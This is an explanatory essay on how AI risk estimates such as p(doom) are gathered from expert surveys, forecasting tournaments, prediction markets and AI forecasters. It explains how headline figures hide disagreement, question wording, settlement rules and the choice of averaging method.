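# Reporting the Spread of AI Risk Estimates

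## What an AI risk estimate is, and what one number leaves out

An AI risk estimate is a probability that artificial intelligence will cause a specified harm, usually by a specified date. The harm can be an accident that kills fifty people or the extinction of humanity. The larger harms have no past cases to count, so an estimate of them has to start from somebody's credence, which is that person's degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a probability. Someone with a 10% credence that a bridge will close this winter should think £1 is a fair price for a ticket that pays £10 if it closes.

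The public mostly sees a headline number, the single figure that stands for a whole survey, model or market. It is usually a mean (the sum of the answers divided by the number of people), a median (the middle answer when they are put in order) or the last price at which a contract traded.

In conversation, people usually call an AI risk estimate "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. The term spread informally, without an agreed definition or time frame, so each speaker supplies both. Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

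### Where the estimates come from

The simplest method is to send researchers a questionnaire. In the largest such survey, by the research group AI Impacts, roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field also asked 111 experts about the beliefs behind their views. A Delphi study is a more elaborate survey, in which the same people answer over several rounds and see how the others answered between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study from late 2025, had 272 experts rate 24 risks over three rounds.

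Forecasting tournaments bring in people chosen for their accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one from June through October 2022 that paired experts on various global risks with superforecasters, people with top records in earlier tournaments. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, from any cause. The institute now also runs a standing panel, LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make new forecasts every month.

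A risk model breaks the question into parts. In the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith laid out a chain of conditions that would all have to hold for a catastrophe, gave each a probability and multiplied the probabilities.

On a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so a price of 10 cents on a one-dollar contract implies a probability of about 10%. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that these markets grew from an obscure hobby into a multi-billion-dollar industry within the past year. They still cover only a small sample of general-interest questions, and Alexander complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that the fine print of those questions invites gaming.

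The newest forecasters are AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard that publishes the median forecast of four leading models. When the dashboard launched in September 2026, the median was a 6% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 in which at least a tenth of humanity dies.

### Two panels with the same average

Suppose two panels, each with 100 people, estimate the probability that AI will cause a certain disaster by 2050. In panel A, all 100 people say 10%. In panel B, 50 people say 0.1% and 50 say 19.9%. Panel B's mean is (50 × 0.1 + 50 × 19.9) / 100, which is also 10%.

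| | Panel A | Panel B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 10% | 10% |
| Median | 10% | 10% (halfway between the two middle answers) |
| Interquartile range | 10% to 10% | 0.1% to 19.9% |
| Members who would accept "about 10%" as their view | 100 | 0 |

The interquartile range, which spans the middle half of the answers, is the only one of the three statistics that differs between the panels. Panel B's median is also sensitive to a single answer. One more member who says 0.1% would lower it to 0.1%, and one more who says 19.9% would raise it to 19.9%. The mean would move only to 9.9% or 10.1%.

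A newspaper could fairly report that the experts on panel A put the risk at one in ten. The same sentence would be false for every member of panel B, because half of them put the risk at one in a thousand and half at about one in five. Readers need to know what the second half believe that the first half don't.

This pattern also occurs in real panels, though less neatly. Field asked respondents to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the claim that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. The average was 3.13, close to neutral, but 43% of respondents agreed with the claim, while safety researchers, only about a tenth of the sample, averaged 1.57. Field interprets this as a split between experts who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent, with beliefs in each camp consistent with one another.

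### What goes missing

Panel B shows how a single number hides disagreement between people. Estimates differed widely in the 2022 tournament. Shendruk (2026) notes in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that answers on extinction by AI before 2100 ranged from 0% to about 75% in nearly every group, while the highest group median was 4.75%.

Within-person uncertainty is something else: the range of outcomes that one forecaster considers possible. It matters most when the question asks for a quantity or a date. The median LEAP expert, asked to assume rapid AI progress, expected Americans to report $70 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031. But the experts also saw a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports. Quoting only the $70 billion makes them sound far surer than they were. (For a yes-or-no question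 the difficulty mostly disappears, since there are only two outcomes and a credence of 10% already divides belief between them.)

A small sampling error doesn't mean that a panel agrees, though people often read it that way. Sampling error is how much the panel's average would vary if the organisers had drawn other people from the same population. If that population splits evenly between panel B's two answers, the average of a fresh draw of 100 people would typically be about one percentage point away from 10%. With 10,000 people, the typical difference shrinks to a tenth of a point, but the two answers are still just as far apart. Sampling error also doesn't account for who chooses to reply. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies, and no formula can recover the others' views from those replies.

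A single number also leaves out resolution, the smallest difference between two estimates that the question and the evidence can support. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist and one of the most pessimistic people in the debate, appears in Field with an estimate of 99% and in Scribner with 99.99%. These differ by less than one percentage point, but they imply a one-in-a-hundred and a one-in-ten-thousand chance that humanity avoids catastrophe, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could tell those apart. The same doubt applies to low estimates. The AI dashboard's launch figure for 2030 was given to two decimals, as 0.47%, although its four models' answers to the same question for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

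The detail most often left out is probably the settlement rule, which defines what would make the answer to a forecasting question yes or no. At a public event in September 2025, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term and, as Axios reported in *Amodei on AI* (2025), gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute cited that interview for a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, although his quoted answer includes no reference to extinction or a period of decades.

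The deadline attached to an estimate can also change when the estimate is reported. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) takes this remark as its starting point. Shendruk quotes the remark accurately but restates the deadline as 2030 a few lines later.

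The rule for what counts as a disaster can change a risk estimate greatly. LEAP allows a fairly clean comparison because the same panel answered two questions in the same weeks about the same year. The experts' median estimate was 62% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, and 2% for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population by then. Either figure could truthfully be reported as "the risk of an AI disaster by 2050", even though they refer to different disasters.

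The conflict between two expert groups looks less dramatic once their definitions of catastrophe are compared. The Delphi experts judged that 18 of their 24 risks each had a more than 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business went on as usual. LEAP's experts put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. But the Delphi study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss, while LEAP's threshold is over 800 million deaths. The groups may well disagree in substance, but we can't tell by how much from these two figures. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened by reporting the Delphi result as a "one-in-five chance" that AI would either acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do enough damage to kill millions of people. That sentence left out financial loss,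 though a purely financial disaster would have counted as a catastrophe in the study.

A rule can also exclude events that most people would expect it to include. LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The answer stayed "no" because Anthropic had already released the models.

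Reports sometimes even misstate what kind of quantity an estimate is. LEAP's organisers at first reported a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the experts had predicted what share of the panel would later choose the "rapid" scenario as the closest match to reality. Readers objected in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, and the institute corrected the wording.

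A single number also leaves out depth of evidence, which is how much evidence stands behind an estimate, and so how far new evidence should move it. Suppose two engineers both put the chance that a pump fails on any given day at 10%. One has watched it for 1,000 days and counted 100 failures. The other has never seen it, and holds the guess about as firmly as if it rested on ten days and one failure. If the pump fails today, the first engineer's estimate goes from 100/1,000 to 101/1,001, or about 10.1%, while the second's goes from 1/10 to 2/11, or about 18%.

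Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI resemble the second engineer's, and some of the people who give them admit it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and Nobel laureate, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" and added, as Harford reports, that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". A headline that quotes only the first remark doesn't tell readers how little evidence supports the figure. Shendruk goes further, calling such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign" and saying readers should disregard it. The contrast with a weather forecast, which rests on physics and long records, is sound, but a hunch can still be useful because people sometimes have to act before better evidence arrives.

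### When one number is enough

For some decisions, a single probability, such as 10%, is enough. Suppose a disaster would cost a fixed $100 million, and a $4 million safeguard would prevent the whole loss. The expected loss, meaning the average over many such situations, is the probability times the size of the loss. At 10%, that is $10 million, so the safeguard is worth buying.

Panel B leads to the same purchase. Its optimists would expect a loss of $0.1 million and decline the safeguard, while its pessimists would expect a loss of $19.9 million and buy it. A decision-maker who gives every member equal weight takes the mean, (0.1 + 19.9) / 2, and again gets $10 million. Because expected loss is proportional to p, the mean of the expected losses always equals the expected loss at the mean probability, however widely the answers vary. Using the median instead could change the decision. One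 extra optimist would have made it 0.1%, and the buyer would have refused the safeguard.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) uses expected lives saved to consider whether mathematicians should work on AI safety. If they could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of the world's population. This calculation doesn't require knowing the initial probability, because a fall from 10% to 9.9% saves as many expected lives as a fall from 1% to 0.9%.

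The argument is correct as long as both camps expect the same damage. If panel B's pessimists also expect twice the damage, $200 million instead of $100 million, the average of the two camps' expected losses is ($0.1 million + $39.8 million) / 2, or just under $20 million. Multiplying the average probability by the average damage gives only $15 million. When beliefs about probability and damage are correlated, the mean probability is no longer enough to determine the average expected loss.

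It also requires a single choice, made now, with no option to wait. Someone who can pay for an investigation before choosing has to know whether there is a dispute for it to resolve, as in panel B, because that affects the value of further research. Someone who will have to revise the estimate next year needs to know the depth of evidence behind it. An analyst who wants to combine a survey with a market price must know whether the two share a settlement rule, and whether the traders had simply read the survey. And a person whose own credence is 1%, and who hears that "the experts say 10%", can't tell from that figure whether every expert disagrees with them or half of the experts put the risk below 1%.

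## How the wording of a question changes the estimate

People can give different estimates when a question is worded slightly differently, which psychologists call a framing effect. If everyone in a survey reads the same wording, the effect can't be seen in the individual answers, their spread or the sampling error. To detect it, survey organisers have to put several versions of a question to similar groups. The few who have tried this with questions about AI have found some very large effects.

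### All tasks or all occupations

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that AI Impacts ran in October 2023 of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. About 15% of those contacted took part, or 2,778 people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question asked about every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116.

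An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do all the tasks ought to be able to do all the occupations, or nearly. A gap of 69 years is hard to square with that. It isn't a fluke of one sample either, since the gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds of the survey. (It is much smaller for the early dates: respondents gave a 10% chance of all tasks by 2027 and of all occupations by 2037.)

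Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but the two questions differed in more than one word. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to estimate when machines could do the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job likely to be among the last that machines could take over. Thinking of such a job probably leads people to give a later date for all jobs. Grace, Stewart and colleagues add in their 2024 preprint that respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

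A news report that researchers expect AI to match humans at everything by 2047 therefore gives only one of two dates that are about equally well supported. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a later reanalysis, combines the two questions.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Organisers can ask about timing in two ways. They can fix a probability and ask for the year ("by when is there a 50% chance?"), or fix a year and ask for the probability ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). Suppose a respondent's credence that machines can do every task rises over time and passes 50% in 2045. She should answer 2045 if asked when the chance reaches 50%, and 50% if asked how likely it is by 2045. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 round, explains that both answers describe the same point on the same curve, but respondents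 in that round answered the two versions differently on every prediction question.

The same thing happened in 2023. Respondents who gave years put the 50% date for all tasks 17 years away, in about 2040, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, in about 2057. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally and got 2047, a date that neither half of the sample gave.

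Changes between rounds are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, because both rounds mixed the two question formats, so most of the framing effect should cancel out. From 2022 to 2023, the 50% date for all tasks moved from 2060 to 2047. That 13-year shift is smaller than the 17-year gap between the formats, but even the half of the 2023 sample that gave later dates expected machines to reach this point in 34 years, compared with 37 years for the whole 2022 sample.

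### Four questions about extinction

The survey also had four questions about the worst outcomes. Every respondent got a general question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task, and divided 100% among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each also got one of three questions that mentioned extinction directly.

| Outcome in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
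| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

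Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet its median estimate was twice as high. The difference between the two means, 3.2 percentage points, is about 2.7 times what sampling error would typically produce with groups of this size, and the medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022. No individual contradicted themselves, because nobody saw both questions. But the groups were random, so the wording is the most likely explanation. Naming a cause probably makes the disaster easier to imagine.

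Answers to the general question suggest that wording affected respondents' estimates. On average, the same people gave 9% to "extremely bad" outcomes but between 14% and 19% to extinction or disempowerment when asked about it directly. If anything, the general question should have drawn the higher figure, since it covered extremely bad outcomes of any kind and let respondents assume that the machines had been built. Perhaps some respondents consider permanent disempowerment bad but not extremely bad. It seems at least as likely that four milder outcomes on the same screen reminded people that things might go well. Grace and colleagues call the answers "mostly consistent", which is a fair description of the medians but overstates how closely the means agree.

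In January 2024, newspaper headlines were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts. Editors could have used 10% or 19% from the same survey. The headlines also left out disempowerment, which would leave people alive, and the disagreement among respondents. For the first question in the table, the interquartile range was 19 points wide. Its lower end must lie between zero and the median of 5%, so its upper end lies between 19% and 24%, and about a quarter of the respondents put the risk at roughly one in five or more.

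AI Impacts ran another round of the survey in 2024, but Grace's *FAQ* on the survey's methods lists that round's results as "coming soon". The most recent answers in the October 2025 journal article are from 2023, so its figures of 2047 and 5% reflect what researchers thought in October 2023.

### Percentages or odds

The largest framing effect in this field comes from a survey of the public. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. Their median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

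In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". It first showed them ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

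The change also reverses how the public compares with other groups. The median superforecaster put extinction from any cause at 1% and the median expert at 6%, so the public's 5% was close to the experts' estimate. After the change, the public's estimate of 1 in 15 million was 150,000 times lower than the superforecasters'.

Both the format and the examples changed between the surveys, so the results can't separate their effects. The examples probably account for much of the difference. People who have to guess an unfamiliar quantity tend to stay near a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring, and both medians ended up just beyond the chance of a baby becoming president. Percentages may anchor people too. The range from 1 to 99 comes to mind first, and anyone whose estimate was 1 in 15 million would have had to write 0.0000067%. One reader made this point in the discussion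 of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's summary of the tournament. Another proposed showing one group the rare events as percentages and another group odds for everyday events, such as rolling a five with a die, which would help to separate the two causes.

The format itself may also affect the answers. People generally see "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%", according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). Someone who wants to say "possible, but very unlikely" might be satisfied with 0.1% but find 1 in 1,000 alarmingly high, and so write a larger X. That would shift the answers in the observed direction, though hardly by a factor of several hundred thousand.

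Most respondents had probably never estimated the probability of human extinction before being asked, and their answers may be little more than a reaction to how the question was asked. It would therefore be a mistake to treat either median as what the public really believes.

Whether experts would react the same way matters more, because headlines report their medians. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller in the tournament, where most experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that an effect this large could shrink a lot and still matter. If the wording lowered experts' estimates by a factor of only a thousand, a 2% chance of extinction from AI would become 1 in 50,000.

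Grace and colleagues consider the same worry about their own survey, but point out that respondents who had thought more about AI risk, and so had more practice with improbable events, gave higher estimates of extremely bad outcomes. This is weak reassurance, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to think about it. A direct test would give experts both forms of the question.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

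Readers of a survey's results can misunderstand a question that the respondents understood. In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues initially reported 23% as the probability of "rapid" AI progress. Respondents had been asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each of three scenarios, slow, moderate or rapid, as the best match for reality at the end of 2030. The 23% was therefore a forecast of the share of panelists who would choose the rapid scenario, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer.

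A forecast of votes doesn't determine a probability. Suppose three panellists each expect, on average, that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid".

| Panellist | What the panellist expects | Average share | Chance that most of the panel chooses "rapid" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Exactly 23% of the panel will choose it | 23% | 0% |
| Ben | A 23% chance that everyone chooses it, otherwise nobody | 23% | 23% |
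| Cara | A 45% chance that 51% choose it, otherwise nobody | 23% (0.45 × 51%) | 45% |

All three write "23%" on the form. Ben is the only one for whom 23% is also the probability that the panel will declare progress rapid, because he expects the panel to be unanimous either way. An average of 23% is consistent with any chance of a "rapid" majority from zero to 46%, which is 23% divided by one half. Ben might also have written 0%, because the question didn't specify whether to give an average or a best guess, and his best guess is that nobody will choose "rapid".

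The criticism began with an Effective Altruism Forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, which first objected to the list of options. The least progress panellists could choose was the slow scenario, in which AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The post's author worried that this would anchor them. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covers slower worlds, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. If so, the eventual votes will depend partly on what panellists think AI can already do, which is one more reason not to read them as a probability of future progress.

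On November 20 the post's author added the objection about votes, comparing the case to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The institute's representative had at first defended the use of probabilities. By December 2, after further argument from another forum writer, titotal, the institute had corrected both the report and its announcement.

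The question was a sensible way to reward accurate predictions. Nobody can measure objectively whether progress was "rapid", so the institute scores predictions against the panel's own verdict in 2030. To learn the probability as well, it could have asked how likely each scenario was to receive the most votes.

### Catastrophe after slow or rapid progress

LEAP used scenarios in another way in its ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. This time the panellists had to assume a scenario and estimate the risk within it. The event was a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. (The Delphi study's much lower bar, as the University of Queensland (2026) reports, also admitted a global collapse of democracy and civil rights.)

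| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarizes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is more than twelve. The text of its summary quotes medians without quartiles, so readers can't see from it how far the experts disagreed. It does give one reason they disagreed, which is that some forecasters expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

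A headline that read "experts see a 10% chance of AI catastrophe this century" would quote the table correctly and mislead its readers, because it drops the condition. To get an unconditional estimate, one has to weight each scenario by its probability. Leaving out the moderate scenario to keep the sum short, the risk by 2100 is

P(catastrophe) = P(rapid) × 10% + (1 − P(rapid)) × 2%.

A 10% chance of rapid progress gives a 2.8% risk by 2100, and a 50% chance gives a 6% risk. The 23% in LEAP's first report was a share of votes, not a probability of rapid progress. If the real probability could be anywhere from zero to 46%, the risk by 2100 could be anywhere from 2% to about 5.7%.

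The condition also covers progress only up to 2030, so the 2% in the slow row includes futures in which rapid progress begins in 2031. The fivefold ratio does not isolate the danger added by speed, because a forecaster who pictures rapid progress may also picture fiercer competition between companies and weaker rules, and the 10% includes the effects of those too. The institute says that its scenarios only "partially" identify the additional risk from rapid progress.

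### How many digits an estimate supports

Nearly all the medians above are 1%, 2%, 5% or 10%. People tend to answer such questions with round figures, and when many choose the same one, the median can look more stable than opinion is. Suppose that in a panel of 100, 40 people say 1% or less, 25 say exactly 5%, and 35 say 10% or more, so the median is 5%. More than 95% of new panels of 100 drawn from the same population would also have a median of exactly 5%. Sampling error therefore looks close to zero, even though three-quarters of the panel gave a different answer. A participant in the discussion of the institute's tournament suggested that rounding may explain why the uncertainty around some of its medians looks so small.

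The AI Impacts survey contains a likely example. Its median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median alone does not show how the answers changed between 2022 and 2023, when the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

Because many people give round answers, "at least 10%" and "greater than 10%" can also describe very different shares of respondents. Grace and colleagues use both phrases for the chance given by the same 51% of respondents to the control question. Only "at least" can be right, because if more than half had answered above 10%, the median would have been above 10%, and it was not.

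Ratios of rounded figures are even less precise than the figures themselves. Suppose people round their estimates to whichever of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% is closest in ratio. An answer of 1% then stands for anything between about 0.7% and 1.4%, and 5% for about 3.2% to 7.1%. LEAP's fivefold increase by 2050, from 1% to 5%, could therefore be anything from about twofold to tenfold.

Finer answers can still be useful. Friedman and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this on forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament. They rounded the forecasts to coarser values, including the few verbal categories that intelligence analysts use, and scored both versions against what happened. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, so the finer distinctions carried information.

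The standard measure in such tests is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If events of some kind happen with frequency q and a forecaster always says f, the average score is

q(1 − q) + (f − q)².

Rounding a correct forecast q to a nearby value r adds (r − q)² to the score. Rounding 37% to 40% adds 0.0009. Rounding 0.1% to 1% adds only 0.000081, less than a tenth as much, although it multiplies the expected loss from a disaster by ten. A test that uses this score can therefore show that rounding makes forecasts on everyday political questions less accurate, yet barely detect the errors that matter most for rare catastrophes.

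The shortage of settled questions is a bigger obstacle. Someone who says 1% and someone who says 0.1% will both usually see nothing happen. It takes about 300 similar, independent questions without an event before 1% starts to look wrong, because a 1% chance would produce that result only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). Separating 10% from 11% takes around 3,600 questions. Geopolitical tournaments can collect many questions that close within a year or two, and forecasters learn from the results. Whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 is a single question, and a "no" can't be confirmed for another 74 years.

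The geopolitical results don't carry over to long-range AI estimates, and the framing effects suggest that these estimates are much less precise. If the median doubles from 5% to 10% when a question names a narrower cause, a difference of that size between two surveys with different wording isn't evidence that their respondents disagree. The second digit of most such estimates is probably noise. Superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, but sampling error alone gave it a range from 0.10% to 0.75%.

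Contributors to the discussion of *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, part of the institute's research plans, considered whether forecasters can tell very small probabilities apart, such as 0.001% and 0.000001%, which differ by a factor of a thousand. If they can't, one cautious response is to treat the smaller figure as the larger one. A commenter objected that most errors are probably overestimates, because people seldom think about one-in-100-million events and so write 0.001% for anything extremely unlikely. If that is right, the cautious response would inflate estimates that are already too high.

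The same commenter suggested asking for the estimate in steps. Forecasters would first choose a range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. Organisers could also show them what their answers imply. A forecaster who puts the risk from all biological threats at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8% is attributing 80% of the danger to natural causes, and may want to change one of the figures after seeing that.

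## How many answers become one figure

There are three common rules for combining many people's probabilities into one headline number: the arithmetic mean (here "the mean"), the median and the geometric mean of odds. The choice seldom matters much when the answers are close to 50%, but with small risks it can change the result by a factor of ten or more.

### Three rules, worked through

Suppose one expert says 1% and another says 10%. Their mean is (1% + 10%) / 2, or 5.5%. The median is also 5.5%, the point halfway between the two answers.

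The geometric mean of odds takes more work. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

1. Convert each answer into odds, o = p / (1 − p). Here 1% becomes 0.01/0.99 = 0.0101, and 10% becomes 0.1/0.9 = 0.1111.
2. Multiply the odds together, which gives 0.001122.
3. Take the nth root, where n is the number of answers. The square root of 0.001122 is 0.0335.
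4. Convert back, p = o / (1 + o). The result is 0.0335/1.0335, or about 3.2%.

If the first expert says 0.1% instead of 1%, the mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. The mean changes little because the expert's answer moved by less than one percentage point, but the geometric mean of odds depends on the ratio between the old and new answers, which differ tenfold.

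(Multiplying the probabilities themselves would be simpler, but the results don't add up. The geometric mean of 1% and 10% is 3.2%, and that of the opposite probabilities, 99% and 90%, is 94.4%. Together they make only 97.6%, although the event must either happen or not.)

A third answer separates the median from the mean and makes it easier to see how each rule handles extremes.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
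| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 90% | 30.4% | 1% | 4.3% |

When risks are small, the mean is sensitive to very high answers but barely affected by very low ones. The median is the same in every row because the middle answer doesn't change. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to both very high and very low answers. A single answer of exactly 0% makes the combined estimate 0%, whatever the other answers are, and a single answer of 100% makes it 100%. If the answers include both, the result is undefined.

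### Arguments for each rule

The best argument for the mean is that it follows from the ordinary rules of probability if exactly one member of the panel is right and nobody knows which. It also gives the correct expected loss when everyone agrees on the damage. The usual objection is that one person can supply nearly the whole figure. If 99 people say 0.01% and one says 90%, the mean is 0.91%. A defender of the mean can reply that a one-in-a-hundred chance of a 90% risk is a risk of 0.9%. That is a good reply if that person had a reason for the answer, but not if they misread the question or mistyped the number.

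The median protects against such mistakes, since an error in one answer can move it no further than the neighbouring answers. It also has some record of success. On the tournament's short-run questions that have since been settled, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. (A standard deviation is a measure of how far values typically lie from their mean.)

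The medians for separate causes don't necessarily add up to the median for all causes together. Imagine three forecasters who each expect a 3% risk of extinction, one entirely from AI, one from nuclear war and one from a pandemic. The median for each cause is zero, but the median for all causes together is 3%. The means do add up, at 1% for each cause and 3% in total. Subtracting a median for AI from a median for "any cause" is therefore an unreliable way to estimate the risk from everything else.

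Supporters of the geometric mean of odds note that it gives the same result whether answers are combined before or after they are revised for new evidence. Suppose a discovery is ten times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, everyone's odds should rise tenfold. The experts at 1% and 10% move to 9.2% and 52.6%, and their new geometric mean of odds is 25.1%. Combining their original answers into 3.2% and then revising that figure also gives 25.1%. With the arithmetic mean, revising first gives 30.9%, but combining first gives 36.8%.

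Reweighting removes this apparent flaw in the mean. The discovery surprised the optimist more than the pessimist, so the pessimist now deserves more weight. If the weights are adjusted for how well each of them predicted the discovery, the mean comes to 36.8% either way. The geometric rule also behaves neatly only if everyone agrees on how strong the evidence is, and people in the debate about AI often disagree about that.

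This rule's bigger weakness is its sensitivity to tiny answers. Changing an answer from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the result about as much as changing it from 10% to 0.01%, yet hardly anyone can tell one in a million from one in a billion. Analysts also have to decide what to do with zeros. If 96 people on a panel of 100 say 1% and four say zero, leaving out the zeros gives 1%, replacing each with one in a million gives 0.69%, and replacing each with one in a quadrillion gives 0.30%. This rule is therefore the hardest of the three to defend for a panel with many answers near zero.

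### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had such a panel. Williams, who wrote up part of the results with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Only 32 of the experts specialised in AI, while the others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on long-run threats in general. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger.

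Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the tournament's four stages in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers next merged these into mixed teams, and in the last stage each team looked at what the other teams had said. People could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them in writing. They typically spent dozens of hours on the process, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which treats the tournament's forecasts as its gold standard for biological catastrophes.

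The recruitment notice offered participants between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to pay people for accuracy, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those whose predictions were more accurate scored higher. Good written arguments could also win prizes.

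An AI catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these medians:

| Median probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
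| AI extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

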